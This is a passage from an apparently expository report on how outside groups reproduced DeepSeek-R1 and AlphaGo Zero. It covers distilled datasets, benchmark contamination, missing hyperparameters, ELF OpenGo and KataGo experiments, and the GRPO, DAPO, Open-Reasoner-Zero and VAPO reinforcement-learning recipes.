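Checking the solutions was also difficult. Bespoke-Stratos's developers first used fixed rules to compare R1's answers with the known ones, and only 25% of the solutions passed. When they had a language model judge the mathematics answers instead, 73% passed. The rules had presumably rejected many correct answers because of how R1 wrote them. A developer who knows only that DeepSeek used "rule-based" rewards could easily lose good data this way.

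### Why the copies needed R1 itself

DeepSeek's collection for stage 3 contains 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Outside groups were able to make their own collections because they could run R1 or use it online. If DeepSeek had published only its report, they would first have had to train a model that could write such examples, which is the harder part of the work.

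Outsiders may have had a better source of reasoning examples than DeepSeek did, because they could use the finished R1. DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning examples came from the model at the end of stage 2, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

The distilled copies reproduced only part of R1's behaviour. Most of their training datasets consist of mathematics and programming, and according to Zhang and colleagues, only DeepSeek included examples unrelated to reasoning.

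### Test problems in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, can raise a model's score without making it any better at new problems. The Light-R1 paper found that several open datasets, including OpenThoughts, Open-R1 and Bespoke-Stratos, contained some of the MATH-500 problems. Many projects had taken questions from the same collection, NuminaMath, so the same test problems could end up in several datasets.

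Zhang and colleagues write that only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention proper checks for test questions in the training data, although their own description of s1 includes such a check. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word pieces with a test question or its solution. It admits that this method misses paraphrases. DeepSeek also could not filter the data that Alibaba had used to train the Qwen models, which most of the copies started from.

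If Hugging Face's May dataset inherited the overlap with MATH-500, its model's true weakness on such problems is larger than the measured 4.5 points. MATH-500 is also a poor way to rank the larger models, because nearly all of those in the survey score above 90%.

AIME 2025 is a cleaner test than AIME 2024 because it took place after Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models. OpenThoughts' 32-billion-parameter model scored 19 points lower on it than on AIME 2024, LIMO's 13 points lower, Light-R1's 9 and s1's 7. DeepSeek's own figures for R1 fell by only 5 points, from 79.8% to about 75%. The larger falls could come from contamination, from skills that carry over less well to new problems or from chance. OpenThoughts led s1 by 11 points on AIME 2024 but was level with it on AIME 2025, despite training on more than a hundred times as many examples.

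### What DeepSeek added in September 2025

Nature published DeepSeek's article on 17 September 2025, eight months after the first report. Scientific American reports that the company added technical details in response to the referees. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, worked at Hugging Face.

The supplement gives the number of questions used for reinforcement learning as 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general requests. The programming total seems to leave out another 8,000 bug-fixing tasks mentioned in the text. Zhang and colleagues list open sets of up to 773,000 mathematics problems, so outsiders' rebuilds were more likely to suffer from badly chosen questions or wrong answers than from too few questions.

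DeepSeek also explained how it had prepared the worked solutions for stage 1. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each of several thousand questions, and the engineers kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model imitated their examples, and people checked the results. For programming problems, DeepSeek had to make its own tests because the competition websites did not publish theirs. A language model wrote candidate tests for more than 7,600 problems. The engineers discarded tests that correct programs failed and selected ones that exposed faulty programs. The January report had mentioned only "predefined test cases", without explaining how they were made.

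Some of the missing settings turned out not to matter much. DeepSeek trained its distilled 7-billion-parameter model with an initial learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and two to three passes through the data. Hugging Face used half that rate and five passes, and still came close to DeepSeek's scores. This result applies to distillation and can't be extended to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts.

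The supplement also put R1's training cost at $294,000. The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* breaks it down as follows, with an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H800, a chip made by NVIDIA:

| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 does not include the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model, salaries, or earlier experiments with smaller models, which ran on other chips. Anyone rebuilding R1, however, could download the base model instead of paying to train it again. R1-Zero's training occupied 512 chips for about eight days, and the whole programme used about a seventh as many chip-hours as BLOOM. A well-funded company could have afforded to repeat it, but would also have needed software that could train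 a model with 671 billion parameters in this way.

The questions and worked solutions were still missing. Scientific American notes that DeepSeek did not publish its training data in the paper. The expanded text announces a public release of the data but gives "xxx" in place of the address.

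## ELF OpenGo's experiments on settings the Go papers left out

When a paper omits a setting, its readers can try several values and compare the results. Facebook's AI researchers did this while building ELF OpenGo, their reconstruction of DeepMind's Go programs. Their experiments show roughly how much a wrong value hurts the results and how much compute it takes to find a better one.

### The missing settings

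Tian and colleagues compared their own settings with those of AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. They could not find four kinds of value in one or both of DeepMind's papers:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | not given | not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss constant | not given | not given | 1 |
| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | not given | 500,000 |
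| Hardware for self-play | not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. After that it always plays the most-tried move. Facebook's team found the AlphaGo Zero paper unclear about whether the network should also learn to predict only the most-tried move in those later positions. The team trained its own network on the full proportions throughout the game.

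The ELF OpenGo paper also leaves a setting unclear. It says the store of recent games held 500,000 games, but also says the programmers split it into 50 queues of at most 4,000 games each, which would hold only 200,000 in total. Facebook released the code, so readers could look for the answer there.

Two of the four gaps were easy to fill. Facebook's team used AlphaGo Zero's figure for the size of the store of games, and members of the Go programmers' mailing list had already worked out roughly how much hardware DeepMind must have used. The exploration and virtual loss constants can't be calculated that way, but a reader might reasonably have copied the values DeepMind published for the original AlphaGo in 2016, which were 5 for exploration and 3 for virtual loss.

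### The exploration constant

The exploration constant is the c in the formula that decides which move the search tries next:

V + c × P × √(total tries) ÷ (1 + N)

V is the move's estimated chance of winning, P the network's probability for it and N its number of tries so far. Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position, 12 of them on minor moves, and is now choosing between moves A and B:

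| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| P | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| N | 79 | 9 |
| Score if c = 0.5 | 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.625 | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.600 |
| Score if c = 1.5 | 0.60 + 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.675 | 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.800 |

With a constant of 0.5, the search tries A again. With 1.5, it switches to B, and if B's V stays at 0.50, it tries B eight times before returning to A. If the constant is too low, the program can miss a good move that looked poor at first, and if it is too high, the program spreads its search over so many moves that it can't look far ahead.

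Tian and colleagues trained networks from scratch with constants of 0.5, 1.5 and 5, for 500,000 updates each. They measured how often each network beat the prototype, an earlier ELF OpenGo network. The network trained with 1.5 did clearly best, but it won at most about 15% of its games because the runs were short. Copying 5 from the original AlphaGo would have produced a weaker player, at least in Facebook's version of the program.

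Each value tested was about three times the one before, so the best constant could be well above or below 1.5. KataGo, a later Go program, uses 1.1.

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine this kind of search with neural networks, found that published constants vary widely, so looking up what other developers used would not have settled the matter. Some developers lower the constant during training, and others raise it for larger problems. The right value also depends on how a program measures V. On a scale from −1 to 1, the differences between moves are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1, so c has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

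### Virtual loss

A Go program can search a position faster by running several searches, called threads, in parallel. Without some correction, they would all follow the same promising line. While one thread examines a line, the program therefore temporarily counts some losses against it, which steers the other threads elsewhere. The virtual loss constant sets the size of this penalty. Facebook's team chose 1 because it has a simple meaning, with each thread counting as one lost game until its result comes in.

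The team then had the prototype play against itself, with one side using a different constant:

| Virtual loss constant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against the default of 1, % | 22 | 37 | 49 | 50 | 32 | 36 | 30 |

Any virtual loss between 0.5 and 1 would probably have worked. With the original AlphaGo's value of 3, the program won 36% of its games, a deficit of about 100 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of search steps added roughly 200 points, so a program with a virtual loss of 3 could make up the difference by searching about 40% longer.

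This experiment covers only play with a finished network. The team did not retrain the network with different virtual loss constants, so the effect on learning could be larger or smaller than the effect on play.

### AlphaZero's training method against AlphaGo Zero's

DeepMind had published two versions of its training method. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to pass a test before it was used for self-play. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. It learned much faster, but readers could not tell how much of that came from the method, because they did not know AlphaGo Zero's hardware.

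Facebook's team started with AlphaGo Zero's version of the training process, in which the machines that played, tested and trained often had to wait for one another, and the players threw away unfinished games whenever a new network took over. The team then switched to a version without these interruptions, which produced games more than five times as fast on the same hardware. Successive networks could then play different parts of one game, but the team found that this did little harm.

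To compare the two methods, the researchers trained a small network with each for 12 hours. With 5 blocks and 64 channels, each network took about 1/64 as much computation to run as the main network. The network trained with AlphaZero's method won all 100 games against the other.

That score probably exaggerates the difference between DeepMind's two systems. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes playing, testing and training in parallel, so DeepMind may have lost less time to waiting than Facebook did. KataGo also tests each new network before using it, yet it learned far more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, so the waiting was probably a bigger problem than the test itself.

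### Nine days or sixteen

For the main run, Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight to update the network. The network had 20 blocks and 256 channels, like the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Facebook updated it 1.5 million times, using 2,048 positions each time. The program played about 13 games per update, or 20 million in all, four times as many as in AlphaGo Zero's run.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with about 7 games per update. Facebook's team found that training suffered when the number fell well below 10, probably because the network was trained on the same positions too often. The team did not explain why AlphaGo Zero could learn from fewer games.

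Their paper gives two durations for the run, 9 and 16 days, which measure different things:

- After 9 days, by the team's reckoning, the network was superhuman.
- After 1.29 million updates, the network reached the version that the team chose as its final model. At a steady pace, this was around day 14.
- The whole run took 16 days.

The 9-day figure is approximate because nobody tested this network against professionals. The researchers inferred its level from games against the prototype, which had beaten professionals. The new network matched the prototype after about a million updates, which would be day 10 or 11 if training ran at a steady pace. On day 9 it was probably slightly weaker, but it could still have been superhuman, since the prototype had beaten the professionals so easily.

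The run may also have been longer than necessary. The team lowered the learning rate after 500,000 updates and again after 1,000,000, but thought that 250,000 updates at each rate might have worked about as well.

### Problems outside the table of settings

Some of the difficulties were unrelated to the settings missing from DeepMind's papers. The network's layers rescale their values using running averages, and in the standard software these averages lagged behind the changing network and weakened its play. The researchers fixed this by recalculating the averages from 50 batches after every 1,000 updates. They added the method to PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for neural networks, so later developers could use it too.

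In another case, the team accidentally set the weight of the error term that trains the network to choose moves to 1/362 of its intended value. The program still became a fairly strong amateur, then almost stopped improving. A bug like this is hard to notice because the program seems to learn normally for a long time. A developer could easily blame the plateau on a setting the papers left out.

If a developer starts 1,000 test games and counts only the first 400 to finish, the result is biased because short games are overrepresented.

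### Matches won by a program that Facebook could not reproduce

Work on ELF OpenGo began in early 2018 (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). The prototype played five games against each of four professionals, Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. It had won all 14 games played by the release on 2 May, and the paper later reported a final score of 20 to 0. The prototype ran on one GPU and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 search steps. Its opponents had unlimited time and earned extra money if they won.

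Twenty straight wins are enough to establish a large advantage. A program that won 86% of its games would have about a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row, so the prototype's true win rate against these players was probably higher. Tian also reports 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals, using only about 2,000 search steps a move, in the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*.

The prototype also won 980 of 998 games against Leela Zero, extending the 198 to 2 result that Facebook announced at the release. Leela Zero's network at the time needed a little over half as much computation per position as the prototype's. Both programs had 50 seconds a move on the same kind of hardware, so Leela Zero could examine more positions with its smaller network.

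These matches show that Facebook had built a superhuman player, but not that its published method produces one, because Facebook's engineers changed the code while training the prototype. The final network is better evidence for the method. The team trained it from scratch after the release, in a stage that Tian's timeline labels "Reproduce our own progress!", and by the end of the run it won 60% of its games against the prototype.

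The paper also rates the final network about 150 Elo points above the prototype, which would imply winning about 70% of games against it. The difference may come from the team's choice of checkpoint, which was not the last one.

Facebook (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not afford to repeat the run even with the code. It therefore also released the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks, so that others could study the training without paying for self-play.

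### Unstable strength and ladders

The network's results against fixed opponents rose and fell throughout the run, and lowering the learning rate did not reduce the swings. Between 300,000 and 400,000 updates, the network became weaker according to a rating that included games against many other versions. A rating calculated only from games between successive versions did not show the decline, so someone rebuilding the system who tested each network only against the previous one could have missed it.

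When the team continued training to 2 million updates with an even lower learning rate, the network barely improved and its strength became less stable. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this happened because the latest networks were so alike that they played nearly identical games.

These swings also make the experiments on settings less reliable. If a network's strength varies a lot between checkpoints, a single run with each exploration constant can distinguish a good value from a bad one, but not two values that perform almost equally well.

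The other unsolved problem was the ladder, a tactic that beginners learn early. One player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and the other keeps escaping by one point, so the stones run diagonally across the board. Whether the group survives often depends on a stone far from where the ladder began. The researchers tested the network on 100 ladder positions. Its results fluctuated throughout training and worsened temporarily after each cut in the learning rate. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 steps reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

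Facebook attributes the program's weakness with ladders partly to its search method. A ladder can last 30 moves or more, and only one sequence is correct. If the search had a 95% chance of picking the right move each time, it would get all 30 right only about 21% of the time. Tian adds in his slides that the program stayed strong because it learned to avoid ladders.

DeepMind had reported that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, and Facebook believes AlphaZero has the same weakness as ELF OpenGo. If that is right, the problem probably comes from the published method rather than a wrong guess at a missing setting.

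### KataGo: a fiftieth of the compute

KataGo began as a personal project of David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street. Like ELF OpenGo, it started from random play and learned only from its own games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu estimates that ELF OpenGo's training took 74 GPU-years, about 50 times as much. KataGo won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, played under different time and search limits.

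After a shorter run, Jane Street announced Wu's first estimate, which was that the new techniques let a program reach a strong professional level up to five times faster than Leela Zero. The longer run raised the estimate to about ten times.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one group of changes at a time and trained for about two days:

| Change | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
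| Search deeply on some moves and briefly on the rest, and train only on the deep searches | 1.37 |
| Make the search try more unlikely moves, but discard the unhelpful tries before training | 1.25 |
| Let parts of the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Also train the network to predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also train it to predict the score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
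| Add hand-written Go knowledge, including which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55 |

These factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks his short runs understate some of the gains and that differences in software and hardware account for part of the rest. He also started with a small network and enlarged it, as Leela Zero's volunteers had done, but none of his ablations measured how much that saved.

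The first four changes are not specific to Go and account for a factor of about 3.6. The ladder inputs supply Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero's designers deliberately left out. KataGo is therefore a way to reach similar strength with less compute, and its success is weak evidence about whether the AlphaGo Zero paper was complete.

KataGo shows that the compute DeepMind used was not a fixed requirement. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 TPU-years. KataGo took 1.4 GPU-years, and Facebook's team found that its GPUs played at about half the speed of DeepMind's TPUs, so KataGo used a small fraction of AlphaZero's compute. But the savings came from new research, some of which drew on older work in computer Go, and Wu could measure his progress against networks that Facebook and Leela Zero had released. A group that wanted to rebuild AlphaGo Zero in early 2018 did not have his results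 and still needed a great deal of hardware or many volunteers.

### What it costs to find the missing values

DeepMind had to search for its settings too. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company tuned the earlier AlphaGo. DeepMind first tested one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value. Each value took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days, or about nine GPU-years. That is about an eighth of what ELF OpenGo's training used, although DeepMind's GPUs were older.

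DeepMind then switched to Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which combination is worth testing next and needed only 50 games per combination. Before the match against Lee Sedol, two rounds of tuning the search settings raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other, a gain of about 100 Elo points each time. The best values were far from those engineers had chosen by hand. Some settings also depended on each other, so changing them one at a time would not have found the best combination. Facebook's published experiments changed settings one at a time, so a joint search might have found a better pair of values than 1.5 and 1.

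Even if DeepMind had published its values, a group with different hardware or shorter searches would have had to tune them, though it would have had a better starting point. The best settings changed when AlphaGo moved from GPUs to TPUs, and they were very different again for the fast games that produced training data. Tuning for those fast games made four versions 129 to 300 Elo points stronger.

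Teams built strong players despite the omissions. Facebook had a superhuman prototype within about four months of starting, and Tian and colleagues considered three other open rebuilds, PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo, about as strong as Leela Zero. If hand-picked settings make a program about 100 Elo points weaker, as AlphaGo's did, about 40% more search can make up the difference.

Missing settings that affect learning take more compute to find, because each value needs its own training run. Facebook's three runs with different exploration constants together made as many updates as the main run. If they used the same network and hardware as the main run, each took more than 10,000 GPU-days. Wu's two-day ablations took less than 60 GPU-days each and still produced players of roughly professional strength, so by then a small group could search for a missing setting by retraining.

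## Experiments that recovered DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning

The distilled copies of R1 were trained on R1's answers, so they could not show whether DeepSeek's report contained enough to repeat its reinforcement learning. In the spring of 2025 several groups tested this, mostly by trying to match a smaller model than R1-Zero, one that DeepSeek had trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Outsiders could download the same base model and use the same test, which made the comparison closer than any available for AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3, although the groups still had to find their own training questions, code and settings.

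### How GRPO works

DeepSeek had published its training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in a 2024 paper on an earlier mathematics model. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage A, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

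A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

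GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. For each token, it tries to increase the smaller of these two quantities:

ratio × A

clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The ratio is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token in a right answer once it has risen by 20%. GRPO averages the result over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from.

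The clipping rule comes from an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, and uses those predictions to calculate the advantages. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the computation of training another network.

### DAPO: from 30% to 50%

On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published their attempt. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's model. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's report had omitted critical details. It then made five changes, each on top of the ones before:

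| Version | AIME 2024, % | Failure that the change addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Leave cut-off answers out of training | 36 | Sound but long reasoning loses reward |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | The model's answers become too alike |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 | The model has little reason to stay within the limit |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | Long, repetitive answers largely escape punishment |
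| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 | The useful part of each batch shrinks |

The training program cut off answers that reached a maximum length and, by default, penalized them even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving these answers out of the updates made training more stable and raised the score by six points.

The second change dealt with entropy collapse, in which a model quickly becomes so sure of its choices that it writes nearly identical answers to the same question. It then has little chance of discovering a better approach. Yu and colleagues blamed the clipping rule. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it. A token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its rise. The team raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability to give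 unlikely tokens more room. It left the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. Before the penalty, right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, earns 0.5.

Plain GRPO gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. It therefore penalized each token only lightly in long answers full of gibberish, and the model learned less than it could have from good long answers. Giving every token equal weight raised the score by only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept the change because it made training more stable.

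The last change addresses the case in which all the advantages are zero. Each batch contained 512 questions with 16 answers each. As the model improved, all 16 answers were correct for more of the questions, so fewer questions contributed to training. The new version discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws more until it has 512 useful ones. This requires generating more answers per batch, but the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score, so training took no longer.

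Yu and colleagues made two other choices whose effects the table does not show. They dropped the KL penalty, because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. They also rewrote their 17,000 training questions so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check reliably. For example, one problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The new version states that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The team released the questions and the training code.

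The table shows that the changes worked as a set, but not how much each contributed. Replacing useless questions might have added less than eight points if the team had done it first. Each score averages 32 attempts at each of the test's 30 problems, but the paper does not report how much scores would vary between repeated training runs, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence on their own.

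### Open-Reasoner-Zero: the same result with PPO

At about the same time, researchers at the company StepFun and Tsinghua University matched DeepSeek's result without GRPO. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had also rewarded its model for following a set format, but Hu and colleagues found that the base model picked up the format quickly without that reward.

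| Test, in per cent | DeepSeek's 32B model | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| AIME 2025 | not reported | 36.0 |

The leads are too small to show that Open-Reasoner-Zero is better, but the match is close on all three shared tests.

Hu and colleagues also stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but steps vary in size, so this does not necessarily mean a tenth of the work. Their run had 1,200 steps, each with 128 questions and 64 answers per question, or about 9.8 million answers in total. DAPO used roughly 5,000 steps, about half of DeepSeek's number, but each update covered only 512 answers, for a total of about 2.6 million, not counting the discarded ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero therefore trained on almost four times as many answers as DAPO in fewer steps.

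PPO worked for Hu and colleagues largely because of the setting λ, which determines how much the final reward affects tokens earlier in the answer. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. At 0.95, a common default, the final reward's influence shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end. A reasoning model's answers can run to thousands of tokens, but only about 0.6% of that influence remains a hundred tokens before the end, where the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. In their experiments, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at 0.95.

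In April 2025, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from another ByteDance team, reported that plain PPO with λ at 0.95 reached only 5% on AIME 2024 from the same base model. The model stopped reasoning and answered the questions directly. Part of the cause was the value model, which the team had started from a network trained to score finished answers, so its predictions for unfinished ones were biased. Hu and colleagues, whose plain PPO run scored 48%, had instead given their value model a random final layer.

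Yue and colleagues then made seven changes and reached 60.4%, 13 points above DeepSeek's model. Three repeated experiments peaked at 60 to 61%, so the result was not a lucky run. They also removed one change at a time from the finished recipe:

| Change removed | AIME 2024, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the value model before the main run | 11 | 49 |
| Use λ = 1 for the value model, whatever the main model uses | 33 | 27 |
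| Move λ closer to 1 for longer answers | 45 | 15 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 46 | 14 |
| Give every token equal weight | 53 | 7 |
| Train the model to imitate its own right answers | 54 | 6 |
| Use fewer questions with 16 answers each | 55 | 5 |

The losses add up to 123 points, although all seven changes together raised the score by only 55. The changes evidently depend on one another, and without a working value model the rest achieve little. Two of them also appear in DAPO, with smaller effects. The higher clipping limit accounted for two points in DAPO and 14 in VAPO, and equal token weights accounted for one and seven. The effect of a missing detail therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so no table of this kind can give a fixed value for each omission.

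### What two working recipes imply about the missing details

DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero reached DeepSeek's score with different algorithms and mostly different fixes, which suggests that no single secret ingredient was essential. The recipes still have much in common. PPO with λ set to 1 and GRPO both compare the final reward with an expected reward, which PPO estimates with a network and GRPO estimates from a group of answers. Both teams dropped the KL penalty and checked final answers automatically. Both also avoided questions that the model always or never solved, though Open-Reasoner-Zero filtered most of them out before training and DAPO filtered them out throughout training.

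Some fixes can also substitute for others. DAPO made 16 updates from each batch of answers, so the ratio could drift away from 1 and clipping mattered. Open-Reasoner-Zero made only one update per batch, while the model was still the one that had written the answers, so the ratio was about 1 and clipping had little effect. A team that did the same would have had little need for DAPO's higher clipping limit.

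Some of the trouble came from the formula that DeepSeek did publish. Four days after DAPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that GRPO encourages long wrong answers because it divides each answer's loss by its length. A wrong answer ten times as long gets a tenth of the penalty per token. The same division reinforces short right answers more strongly than long ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

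Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. The formula could therefore have caused some of the growth in answer length that DeepSeek saw as R1-Zero learned to reason, which is one of its best-known observations. Liu and colleagues found the same length problem in five open programs for PPO, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, so a team could match DeepSeek's score without fixing the problem.

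The missing information still made reproduction harder. Plain GRPO fell 17 points short in DAPO's set-up, and a common PPO setting failed almost completely in VAPO's. Experienced teams with large clusters found working recipes in about two months, but a small group with enough compute for only one run might have concluded that the method did not work. The experiments also do not show what DeepSeek did. It may have used similar fixes or avoided the problems with different settings or questions.

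### How much of the ability was already in Qwen

All three recipes started from Qwen2.5-32B. If that model was unusually easy to improve, their success is weaker evidence of how well DeepSeek's method works in general.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models from four families in the same way. They used a version of GRPO with equal token weights, about 8,000 school mathematics problems per model and no reward for format. The table shows seven of the models. The first two columns of results are averages over six mathematics tests, and the AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts.

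| Base model | Average before, % | Average after, % | AIME 2024 before, % | AIME 2024 after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

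Every model improved, and the average gains outside the Qwen family were about as large as those within it, so the method does not depend on Qwen. But the starting model limited what the training could achieve. The small models from other families improved mostly on easy problems and still solved almost nothing on AIME, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 15.6%. A group that had chosen Llama-3.1-8B and judged its rebuild by AIME would have seen no progress.

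Training also affected the models differently. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work or went back to try another approach before training, but did so in about half of its answers afterward. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already did this often and changed little. Training also raised Mistral-Small-24B's score by 13 to 30 points when it had up to 128 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right. If training had only made the model better at picking answers it could already produce, this gain should have mostly disappeared with so many attempts.

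Zeng and colleagues also tested two choices that a rebuilder has to make, how strictly to enforce the answer format and how hard the training questions should be. A strict format penalty made Llama-3.1-8B's training collapse, because the model lost reward for correct answers in the wrong format. Question difficulty had to suit the model. Mistral-7B collapsed on the hardest set, where it rarely earned a reward, while Qwen2.5-7B did best on that set and worst on the easiest.

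Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen models before any reinforcement learning. A base model normally continues a text, so developers wrap each question in a template, standard text that prompts the model to answer. The Qwen2.5 models needed no template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five tests with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Alibaba had trained its mathematics models partly on question-and-answer data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models learned from this data to answer questions directly.

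The choice of template can make reinforcement learning look much more powerful than it is. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.9% with DeepSeek's template and 33.1% without one. After training on suitable questions, it reached about 40% either way, a gain of about 32 points with the template and 7 without. Much of the training with the template went into recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

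Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO and Qwen's template to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. Llama-3.2-3B improved very little under similar training unless they first trained it on extra mathematical text.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not Qwen. Liu and colleagues ran this base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it, too, already wrote "wait" and "Aha!" and sometimes rechecked its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but answers with such passages were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek's training therefore strengthened a habit that the base model already had, so the choice of base model is part of the method.

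### Random rewards and remembered test problems

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about many experiments with Qwen. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. They also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

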